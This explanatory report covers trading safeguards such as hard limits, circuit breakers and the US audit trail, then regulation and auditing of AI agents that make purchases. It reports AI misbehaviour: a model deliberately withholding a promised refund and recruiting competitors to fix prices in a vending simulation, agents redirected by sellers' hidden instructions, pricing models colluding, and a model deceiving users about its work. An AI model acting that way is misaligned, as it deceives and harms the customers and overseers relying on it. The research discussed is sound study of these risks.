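According to the FCA, Citigroup's hard limits blocked $255 billion of a trader's mistaken $444 billion sell order, but the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually during the day. A pop-up window had displayed 711 warnings. The trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling, and he could dismiss all the warnings without reading the rest. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what he had intended, before he noticed and cancelled the order. The main Swedish share index briefly fell by about 8 per cent. Citigroup lost about $48 million, and British regulators fined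 it £61.6 million in 2024.

The incident was almost an experiment comparing hard limits with warnings. The hard limits blocked more than half of the order without needing anyone's attention, while the warnings stopped none of it, probably because of something like the approval fatigue that Anthropic found among its testers. The rest was sold gradually, which gave the trader time to cancel more than 99 per cent of it. The FCA found that Citigroup's real-time monitoring had passed on alerts too slowly.

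A limit on the total value of a basket would have rejected the whole $444 billion order, and no plausible customer needs to sell that many shares in a morning. Citigroup's limits applied to parts of the basket, so they let through the parts that looked acceptable on their own. Knight's small trades had exposed much the same weakness ten years earlier.

### Halting the market

Under rules in force since 2013, American exchanges also halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The older thresholds started at 10 per cent, so the crash of 2010 did not trigger them.

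A separate system covers individual stocks. For large companies, it usually prevents trades more than 5 per cent above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. Shares can therefore no longer fall to a cent within moments, as some did in 2010, unless the system fails.

The price-band system failed on 3 June 2024, when a software fault led to incorrect bands. Shares in Berkshire Hathaway, one of the largest American companies, appeared to lose more than 99 per cent of their value, and the New York Stock Exchange had to cancel trades.

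Trading halts work best against a fall caused by faulty software or a temporary shortage of buyers, because a pause gives people time to notice that prices make no sense. They do less when investors have good reason to sell. Market-wide halts took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on one of those days the S&P 500 still closed 12 per cent down.

Badly designed halts can make a fall worse. In August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in one day made it hard to value funds whose price depends on the shares they hold. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt that paused trading after a 5 per cent move and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The halt closed the market twice in its first week, the second time within half an hour of opening. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before they were locked in, and the authorities suspended the scheme after four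 trading days.

### A record of every order

The SEC had trouble reconstructing the 2010 crash, so three weeks after the crash it proposed a single database of orders. This became the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the CAT works and asks whether to keep it.

Exchanges and brokers report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) every step of an order for American shares or share options: its creation, any transfer between firms, any change or cancellation, and any resulting trade. Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker passes the order to a second firm, which buys 600 on one exchange and 400 on another. Each firm reports its part with its own identifier for the order. The CAT links these identifiers, so a regulator can follow the order from the investor to both trades.

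Clocks alone could not establish this sequence. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC's latest proposal would require most of the firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, with checks before the market opens and during the day. Two clocks that meet this standard can still differ by 100 milliseconds, and Knight would have made about 150 trades in that time. European rules are much stricter for the fastest traders, whose clocks must be accurate to within 100 microseconds. Even the American standard is 20 times as strict as Europe's rule for a car's decision log, which must be accurate to within one second.

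Regulators can use the CAT only to review past trading. Firms report each day's activity by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, and regulators get the raw data a day later and the corrected, linked version six trading days after the event. On that schedule, investigators of the 2010 crash would have had linked data on 14 May, four days before they published their preliminary findings. But the CAT doesn't cover futures, where the main fall began, so the investigators would still have needed the futures exchange's records.

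The consolidated audit trail was meant to speed up investigations like the one into the 2010 flash crash, but building it took far longer than that investigation. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the system fully operational in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

### Who pays for the CAT, and who can look

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the consolidated audit trail (CAT) would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After several rounds of cuts, the budget for 2026 is about $156 million. The SEC approved further savings in March 2026, including shorter data retention and less processing, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

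Much of the overrun comes from growth in trading. The original plan was based on 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion in 2024, about ten times as many. The system costs less per record than planned. The 2016 estimate works out at about $3.80 per million records, while the 2026 budget would be about $1 per million at the 2024 volume. A regulator that requires logs from AI systems could easily underestimate their volume in the same way.

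The costs led to a long dispute because brokers had to pay without controlling the spending. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, run the CAT through a committee on which brokers have no vote. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Under the temporary replacement, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third. Opponents have also challenged the replacement in court.

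Critics also objected to a government database that could show what every American investor bought and sold. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the American Securities Association, a trade group, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC first let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, then names and addresses, and in January 2026 it removed the requirement to collect customer information altogether. The CAT now identifies each customer by a code, so regulators can follow one person's trading across several brokers but have to ask a broker for the name.

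This is a sensible compromise, since most market surveillance doesn't need names. But it moves some of the risk to the older system that regulators usually use to request customer details. Firms have ten business days to answer these requests. One group warned the SEC in a comment that a single answer could contain tens of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as before. Legis1 reports that several exchanges and large trading firms had supported public funding, as had SIFMA, the brokers' trade association. SIFMA also argues for SEC control in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. The comment period runs until 25 January 2027. The change would make one agency answerable for both the cost and the privacy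 of the database. It would also make the main record of American share trading depend on the annual federal budget, so Congress could weaken the CAT without changing any rule.

### Manipulation that only records reveal

Hard limits and halts respond to things a computer can measure immediately, such as an order's size or a fall in price. Market manipulation is harder to block because each order may be acceptable by itself.

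In spoofing, a trader creates a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders he intends to cancel. Suppose he wants to buy 100 shares cheaply. He offers 5,000 shares for sale slightly above the current price. Other traders see the apparent rush to sell and lower their prices, and he buys his 100 shares and cancels the large offer. A record of completed trades would show only an ordinary purchase of 100 shares. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would also show the cancelled offer, and a regulator could check whether the trader did the same thing hundreds of times.

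Even complete records don't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with spoofing in the futures market, including on the day of the 2010 crash. He later pleaded guilty, though economists disagree about whether his orders contributed much to the crash. The exchange, CME, had told the Senate a year before his arrest that it kept a complete record of "every message, every order and every trade", so the evidence existed for nearly five years before he was charged. According to Bloomberg, CME had also warned Sarao about his trading, and he appears to have rebuffed the warnings.

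Firms can overlook their own records too. In 2024 JPMorgan agreed to pay the CFTC $200 million because it had left billions of orders out of its surveillance for manipulation between 2014 and 2021. In January 2025 the investment firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in SEC penalties over weaknesses in its controls on trading models. Its staff had known since 2019 that people could change the models without approval, but the firm didn't fix this until 2023. In the meantime one employee altered 14 models, which cost some clients about $165 million and earned others more than $400 million. Order limits would not have caught this, because the altered models placed orders of normal size.

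The public record suggests that hard limits are the best protection against large mistakes, provided that they apply to orders in total as well as individually, and that halts and kill switches contain the mistakes that get past them. Manipulation and slow, hidden faults come to light afterwards, often years later. However, the record is biased because it consists mostly of failures. Brokers don't publish how many mistaken orders their limits block, so outsiders can't tell how often the controls have prevented a loss like Knight's. A regulator could collect these figures cheaply, and they would show whether the limits are stopping mistakes or are set too high to block anything.

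### AI in trading

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to trading systems that use AI, but some have warned of new problems. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee suggested that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. It also worried that firms using similar models would all buy or all sell at the same time.

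The second danger is difficult for any one firm's controls to catch. If 50 firms each have a limit of $200 million and their models all sell at once, sales can reach $10 billion while every firm stays within its limit. Market-wide halts are the main defence, as they would be with simpler software.

A model that learned to manipulate prices would make enforcement difficult. The legal definition of spoofing requires an intention to cancel the order, which prosecutors often prove with a trader's messages or instructions to a programmer. A model trained only to make money might place and cancel orders in the same pattern without being told to. The order records would still show the pattern and the harm, so a rule against the conduct itself would be easier to apply than one that depends on intent.

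In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that their multi-step reasoning could make their actions hard to trace. A hard limit on order size doesn't depend on tracing that reasoning. It blocks an oversized order whether the order comes from forgotten code, a mistyped number or an AI agent, provided the agent can't raise the limit itself.

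## Purchases and payments made by AI agents

A broker's limits can block a mistaken order because the mistake is usually in a number, such as an impossible quantity. An AI agent that shops for a household can make mistakes that no limit detects. It may stay within its budget but buy the wrong coffee, or pay 4 per cent more for the right one than the shop next door charges. The user may notice the wrong coffee but will probably never learn about the higher price.

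### Shopping with Dots and Muse

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Depending on the access a user grants, the agents can browse the web, send emails and make purchases. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the price of a television falls by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The agent notices the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada by early November (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*).

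Meta and OpenAI both still ask the user before any payment is made. Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026) describes a similar process for OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan, which creates a record of what the agent may buy. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card.

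This is per-decision supervision, but only of the last decision. On the approval screen, the user could spot a wrong size or an absurd price but couldn't tell whether the agent had passed over a cheaper offer, because the screen shows only the chosen basket. If the agent shops often, users may also start approving purchases without reading them, as the testers of coding agents did.

OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Agents may not be ready for this. The most advanced models failed more than a third of everyday tasks on ShellBench, a test built from more than 10 million anonymised interactions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech, 2026). Many of those failures were presumably harmless, since an agent that doesn't complete a purchase spends no money.

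### What the law counts as authorised

European payment law assumes that the payer is present. Under EU and British rules, a bank must usually authenticate a customer with two independent elements, which can be something the customer knows (such as a PIN), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, points out that an agent can't supply these in the ordinary way and that no current rule explicitly provides for authentication by anything other than a person.

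For online payments, the EU also ties the authentication to a specific amount and payee. If either changes, the approval becomes invalid. This protects customers against a fraudster who alters the payment after they approve it. But if someone asks an agent on Monday to buy printer ink whenever the price falls below €25, nobody yet knows the amount or the seller.

The exceptions fit agents only partly. A bank may skip authentication for online payments of up to €30 until the customer has made five in a row or spent €100 since the last check, depending on which limit the bank uses. An agent making 30 purchases a month at €11 each would still need its user for about every sixth purchase under the first limit. A customer can also authenticate once and let a particular seller take later payments, as with a subscription. If a payment is more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the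 customer has eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund. This is a sensible rule for delegated spending, but it covers only one known seller, and an agent is useful mainly because it chooses between sellers.

In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from bank accounts, including debit card payments. It limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers, defined as those that someone else initiates without actual authority and that don't benefit the customer. But if the customer gave that person the card or access code, the transfer generally counts as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to make transfers. Under the official commentary, this is true even if the person exceeds the customer's instructions. A father who lends his daughter a debit card for $20 of petrol is therefore liable if she spends $200.

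An agent that exceeds its instructions is much like a daughter who is given a parent's access code and spends more than she was allowed to. But Regulation E's drafters had people and organisations in mind, and it is unclear whether a bank could treat the agent's provider as the person who received the code. If it could, a customer whose agent bought a $900 laptop instead of a $90 one might have no claim against the bank. Credit cards come under a different regulation with its own test of authority, so the outcome could depend on whether the agent used a debit or credit card.

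### New European rules and a British regulator

The EU is replacing its payment rules with a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman (2026) in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. The regulation was not yet law when he wrote on 2 November, because the European Parliament still had to vote at second reading. The chair of Parliament's economic committee had said she would recommend accepting the text unamended. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Sartor and Orban, in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected compliance in the first half of 2028, but publication in early 2027 would delay that until towards the end of 2028.

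New EU rules require payment firms to offer spending limits and blocking features, and to cover customers' losses in full if the firms lack robust fraud prevention, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*. Spending limits restrain a mistaken AI agent as well as they restrain the human fraudsters lawmakers had in mind.

Payment Expert (2026) reported that Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, committed in March 2026 to considering whether payments made by AI agents need new or different rules. By October it was planning a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

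In November the FCA set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a financial firm and its senior managers stay responsible for an AI system even if someone else built it. Firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what it may do and what consents exist. The FCA also asked them to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all. A technology company whose agent moves money or arranges credit may need authorisation, however it describes itself.

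The British government is removing some authentication requirements from technical standards so that the FCA can write more "outcome-based" ones, according to a joint response from the FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). Authentication is thus moving from a design standard towards a performance standard. A bank could then justify a new way of approving an agent's purchases by showing that the method keeps fraud low.

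### A payment mandate, step by step

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy, and within what limits. Google and more than 60 other companies announced a common format for these records, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. In its original design, a user could authorise an agent to buy, for example, a replacement water filter for no more than $40, by Friday.

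1. The user signs an *intent mandate* on a phone or computer. It describes the filter and can state a price limit, the permitted sellers, an expiry date and whether the user must confirm the final basket.
2. The agent looks for offers. A seller replies with a basket and signs it, which commits the seller to those items at that price.
3. If the user is present, the user signs the basket too, and it becomes a *cart mandate*. Otherwise the agent relies on the intent mandate, and a seller who doubts that the basket matches it can insist that the user confirm.
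4. The agent sends the card network and the bank a *payment mandate*, which links the payment to the basket and discloses that an agent is involved and whether the user was present. The bank can approve, refuse or ask the user for a further check.
5. The signed documents remain as evidence of who agreed to what.

The signatures use the same kind of cryptography as a hash-chained log, so nobody can change the price limit afterwards without detection. They also help the bank tell a legitimate agent from someone using a stolen card. Freshfields notes that many payment requests in quick succession normally suggest a stolen card, but a legitimate agent can produce the same pattern in seconds.

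A computer can easily check the price, the seller and the date against the mandate, but it can't check whether a purchase meets the instruction "a warm coat that my mother would like". The record will show the instruction and the purchase, but not whether the coat was a good choice.

### Who pays for a bad purchase

The mandate makes some disputes much easier to resolve. If the agent paid $55 for the filter, it exceeded its limit. If the seller signed a basket listing one filter and sent a different one, the seller is at fault. The remaining disputes are over purchases that were within the limits but that the user wouldn't have made.

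In *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, the law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and a clear division of liability for error, hallucination and fraud. It gives the example of a user who sets an agent a budget of £100 a month. The user hasn't specifically authorised any single transaction, so it is unclear which ones are "unauthorised". The firm suggests regulators may split authorisation into stages, beginning with whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain parameters.

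Britain's rule on reimbursing people tricked into sending money to fraudsters is another possible model. The victim's payment firm must usually reimburse them, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Freshfields warns that a similar rule for agents could be expensive for payment firms, which might try to share the risk with agents' developers by contract.

A reasonable rule would have the bank refund any purchase outside the signed limits and recover the money from the agent's provider, since the provider is the one able to fix the software. British insurers similarly pay the victims of driverless car accidents first and can then claim the money back from whoever is liable. For purchases within the limits, ordinary consumer law helps with some mistakes. EU customers can generally return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, but this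 right doesn't cover fresh food or hotel bookings for fixed dates, so an agent should need confirmation for those more often than for returnable goods such as batteries. Refund rules won't help users who never notice that they overpaid.

### How shopping differs from driving

Purchases by AI agents meet, to varying degrees, the conditions that make indirect regulation workable for driverless taxis. With taxis, outsiders can recognise and count crashes, and human drivers provide a benchmark. One company usually runs the fleet, failures tend to be visible, and each car provides evidence about others running the same software.

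Auditors can measure harm when an agent breaks its mandate or pays more than necessary for an identical product. For most other purchases, harm depends on preferences that the user may never have stated. An auditor who finds that an agent chose the $14 coffee over the $9 one can't tell whether the agent made an error or chose what the user would have preferred. Testers can avoid this problem by giving the agent tasks with a known best answer, such as finding the cheapest four-pack of a named battery that will arrive by Friday. The results would apply only to purchases that can be specified this exactly.

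No register records human shoppers' mistakes the way accident registers record drivers' crashes, so regulators would have to create the benchmark themselves. They could pay a few hundred people to do the same shopping tasks as the agents, then compare prices, errors and returns. This test would show whether agents do worse than the people they replace, and it would cost far less than driving autonomous cars 275 million miles.

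A robotaxi's operator is easy to identify, but a purchase by an AI agent may involve the model's developer, the company offering the agent, a wallet, a card network, two banks and a shop. The shop may not know that an agent is buying. Shops that try to block agents can't tell Meta's Muse from any other bot, according to *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (Rijo, 2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that British law doesn't yet define an agent's identity. A regulator can easily target companies as large as OpenAI and Meta, but a freely downloadable agent running on someone's home computer may have no operator except its user.

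Pooling evidence across users should be a strength of this approach, since millions of them share a few models. But the UN's vehicle rules assume that a car doesn't change its driving by learning on the road, and personal agents are meant to learn about their users. OpenAI advertises that Dots learn what matters to each user. Two agents with the same model but different memories may choose different shops, so a clean record for one household's agent is weaker evidence about another's. Purchase logs are also very sensitive, because they can reveal an illness or a pregnancy. Auditors would need something like the coded customer identities in the American trading database.

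The most important difference between purchasing agents and robotaxis is that sellers gain from a purchasing agent's mistakes. A shop can try a hundred versions of a product description and keep the one that agents choose most often, whereas pedestrians don't study how to make a robotaxi misjudge the kerb. The rule of three assumes a constant risk, but an agent that passes 300 tests against this month's tricks may still fail against one invented next month.

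### Agents in simulated markets

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and asked models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose products. They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating and labels to isolate the effect of each. All the models favoured the top row of the page but preferred different columns. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to choose those the platform endorsed. A seller could gain a substantially larger share of sales by making small changes to a product's description to appeal to the model.

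In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft tested a market with 100 agents buying for customers and 300 selling for businesses. Every model they tested strongly tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. The researchers also let some sellers cheat by using fake credentials, false claims of popularity or hidden instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, but with GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the hidden instructions redirected every payment to the cheating seller.

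These models are now old, and current ones probably resist the known tricks better. But sellers will also have better models, and the preference for first offers affected strong and weak models alike. A provider could remove much of this preference without improving the model, by making the agent wait for several offers and then showing it the offers in random order.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees and agreed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Employees with a stronger model got better prices, by $2 to $3 an item, but those with the weaker model rated their deals as about equally fair. The trial was small and took place among colleagues, but it supports the worry that users won't notice a modest loss, even on physical goods.

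### Software that keeps prices high

An agent can also find the best offer in a market where every offer is too expensive. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed how this could happen in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two simple learning programs set prices for competing products over many rounds, with no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate. In the main version, each product cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a single owner of both products would charge about 1.92. The researchers measured where the programs' profit π fell between these two outcomes:

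$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_{\text{competition}}}{\pi_{\text{monopoly}} - \pi_{\text{competition}}}$$

On a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (full monopoly), the programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. They had in effect learned to punish competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

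That took a very large number of rounds, but language models need far fewer because they have already learned a good deal about pricing from their training data. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds, and prices soon rose above the competitive level. Harmless-looking changes to the instructions affected how high prices rose.

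Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance from vending machines. According to *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model messaged its competitors to recruit them into a price-fixing arrangement, and promised a customer a refund that it deliberately never paid. The model may have recognised that the customers weren't real, but the unpaid refund still shows why an auditor should compare promises in a shop's messages with payments from its account.

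In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues used sudden changes in how German petrol stations set prices to identify which ones had probably adopted pricing software. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

No audit of buyers' agents would detect this overpricing. If every shop charges $1.90 for something that would sell for $1.50 under competition, an agent that pays $1.90 has found the lowest price and passes the audit. Competition authorities would need the sellers' records, including costs and price histories. They may also need new law, since a cartel case usually requires some form of agreement and there was none between the programs in the 2020 experiment.

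### A household agent

Suppose a household wants an agent to make about 40 purchases a month. Of these, 32 are small, averaging $11, and eight are larger. The following settings are invented, but existing technology could support most of them.

| Rule | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | $400 a month and $50 a day without confirmation | Bounds the loss from any fault |
| Free purchases | Under $25, from sellers the household has used before | Saves attention for larger decisions |
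| Confirmation | Anything else, and every subscription or non-refundable purchase | Catches costly mistakes while the user can still stop them |
| Log | The request, the offers compared, the signed basket, the payment and any refund | Lets an auditor judge the choice as well as the payment |
| Audit | A random sample of purchases across all users, which an outsider selects | Finds errors that no household would notice |
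| Standard | At most 0.5 per cent wrong purchases, and prompt refunds for breaches of the mandate | Tells the provider and the auditor what counts as failure |

The wallet or the bank should enforce the cap, so that the agent can't raise it. A daily total matters because an agent could otherwise split a $100 order into five $20 ones, much as Knight Capital's small trades escaped any limit on a single order. With these settings, a hijacked agent could spend at most $350 before a weekly review. The household would get perhaps ten requests a month instead of 40, so it would be more likely to read them.

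The log should draw on the seller's and the bank's records as well as the agent's own account. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

A low refund rate may mean that the agent shops well, that users don't notice its mistakes, or that returning things is too much trouble. Rates also depend on the product, since people return clothes more often than soap whether or not an agent chose them. The fairest comparison is with the refund rate for people who buy the same goods themselves, considered together with the share of valid refund requests that the provider paid.

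### How many purchases to check

By the rule of three, if 1 per cent of purchases are wrong, an auditor has to check about 300 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. The household would need more than nine months to make that many small purchases, and would have to check every one. The provider would probably have changed the model by then, so at this error rate audits can only work if they pool purchases from many households.

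The auditor also has to recognise an error when they see it. If they miss half of the errors because those errors depend on private preferences, the sample must grow to about 600.

An agent that meets the 0.5 per cent standard still makes some errors, so finding one error doesn't show that the rate is 1 per cent. To distinguish between the two rates, an auditor could check 2,000 purchases and fail the provider if 16 or more were wrong. A provider exactly at the standard would fail about 5 per cent of the time, and one with twice the permitted rate about 84 per cent of the time. At ten minutes each, the checks would take one person about 42 working days, a trivial expense for a service with millions of users.

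Random sampling is poor at finding a concentrated attack. A seller might learn to fool the agent every time but account for only one purchase in 1,000, so a random check of 2,000 purchases would include only about two of its sales. The auditor should take extra samples from new sellers and from those whose sales to agents have suddenly risen.

Overpayment needs its own measure. An agent that pays 3 per cent too much on $350 of small purchases a month costs a household $10.50, and no one will sue over that. If 11 million households used the agent, together they would lose about $115 million a month. An auditor could detect the overpayment by sampling purchases and checking, soon after each one, what the same item cost elsewhere.

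If the audit finds too many errors, the provider can require confirmation for every purchase in the affected category the same day. This is much easier than intervening in a fleet of cars, which could leave vehicles stopped in the middle of a road.

### Objections from consumers and industry

Consumer advocates worry about whose interests the agent serves. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, has worked with Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab on "loyal agents" that would put the user's interests first. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots*. If one shop sells a kettle for $50 and pays a 2 per cent commission, and another sells it for $52 and pays 8 per cent, the provider earns $1 from the first and $4.16 from the second. OpenAI isn't taking a cut for now, Constantin reports. A spending cap doesn't prevent this conflict of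 interest, so the log should include any commission and the audit should test whether it affects what the agent buys.

Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, reports that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Meta revised Muse's terms in talks with Britain's competition and consumer authority before launching there, but the authority did not detail the changes, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). Users therefore can't easily tell what protection they gained.

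The financial industry mainly objects to the timing of new rules. UK Finance (2025), the British banks' trade body, argues against premature rules and says regulators should target points of genuine uncertainty so as not to slow useful products. Liability seems to be one such point. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that only 41 per cent of those asked had high confidence in the existing frameworks. But GoCardless, a payments company, does not want to wait for problems to appear. Its *AI Adoption Plan* calls for identity, mandates, consent and the power to revoke them to be in place first.

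Some companies block AI agents. United Airlines said in November that it would stop them from booking tickets, and Amazon doesn't let them buy on its site. A seller may have good reasons, such as preventing fraud, but it may also prefer customers who don't compare prices. If the largest sellers exclude agents, an agent can follow its mandate perfectly and still miss the best offer, and an audit that covers only the shops open to the agent won't reveal this.
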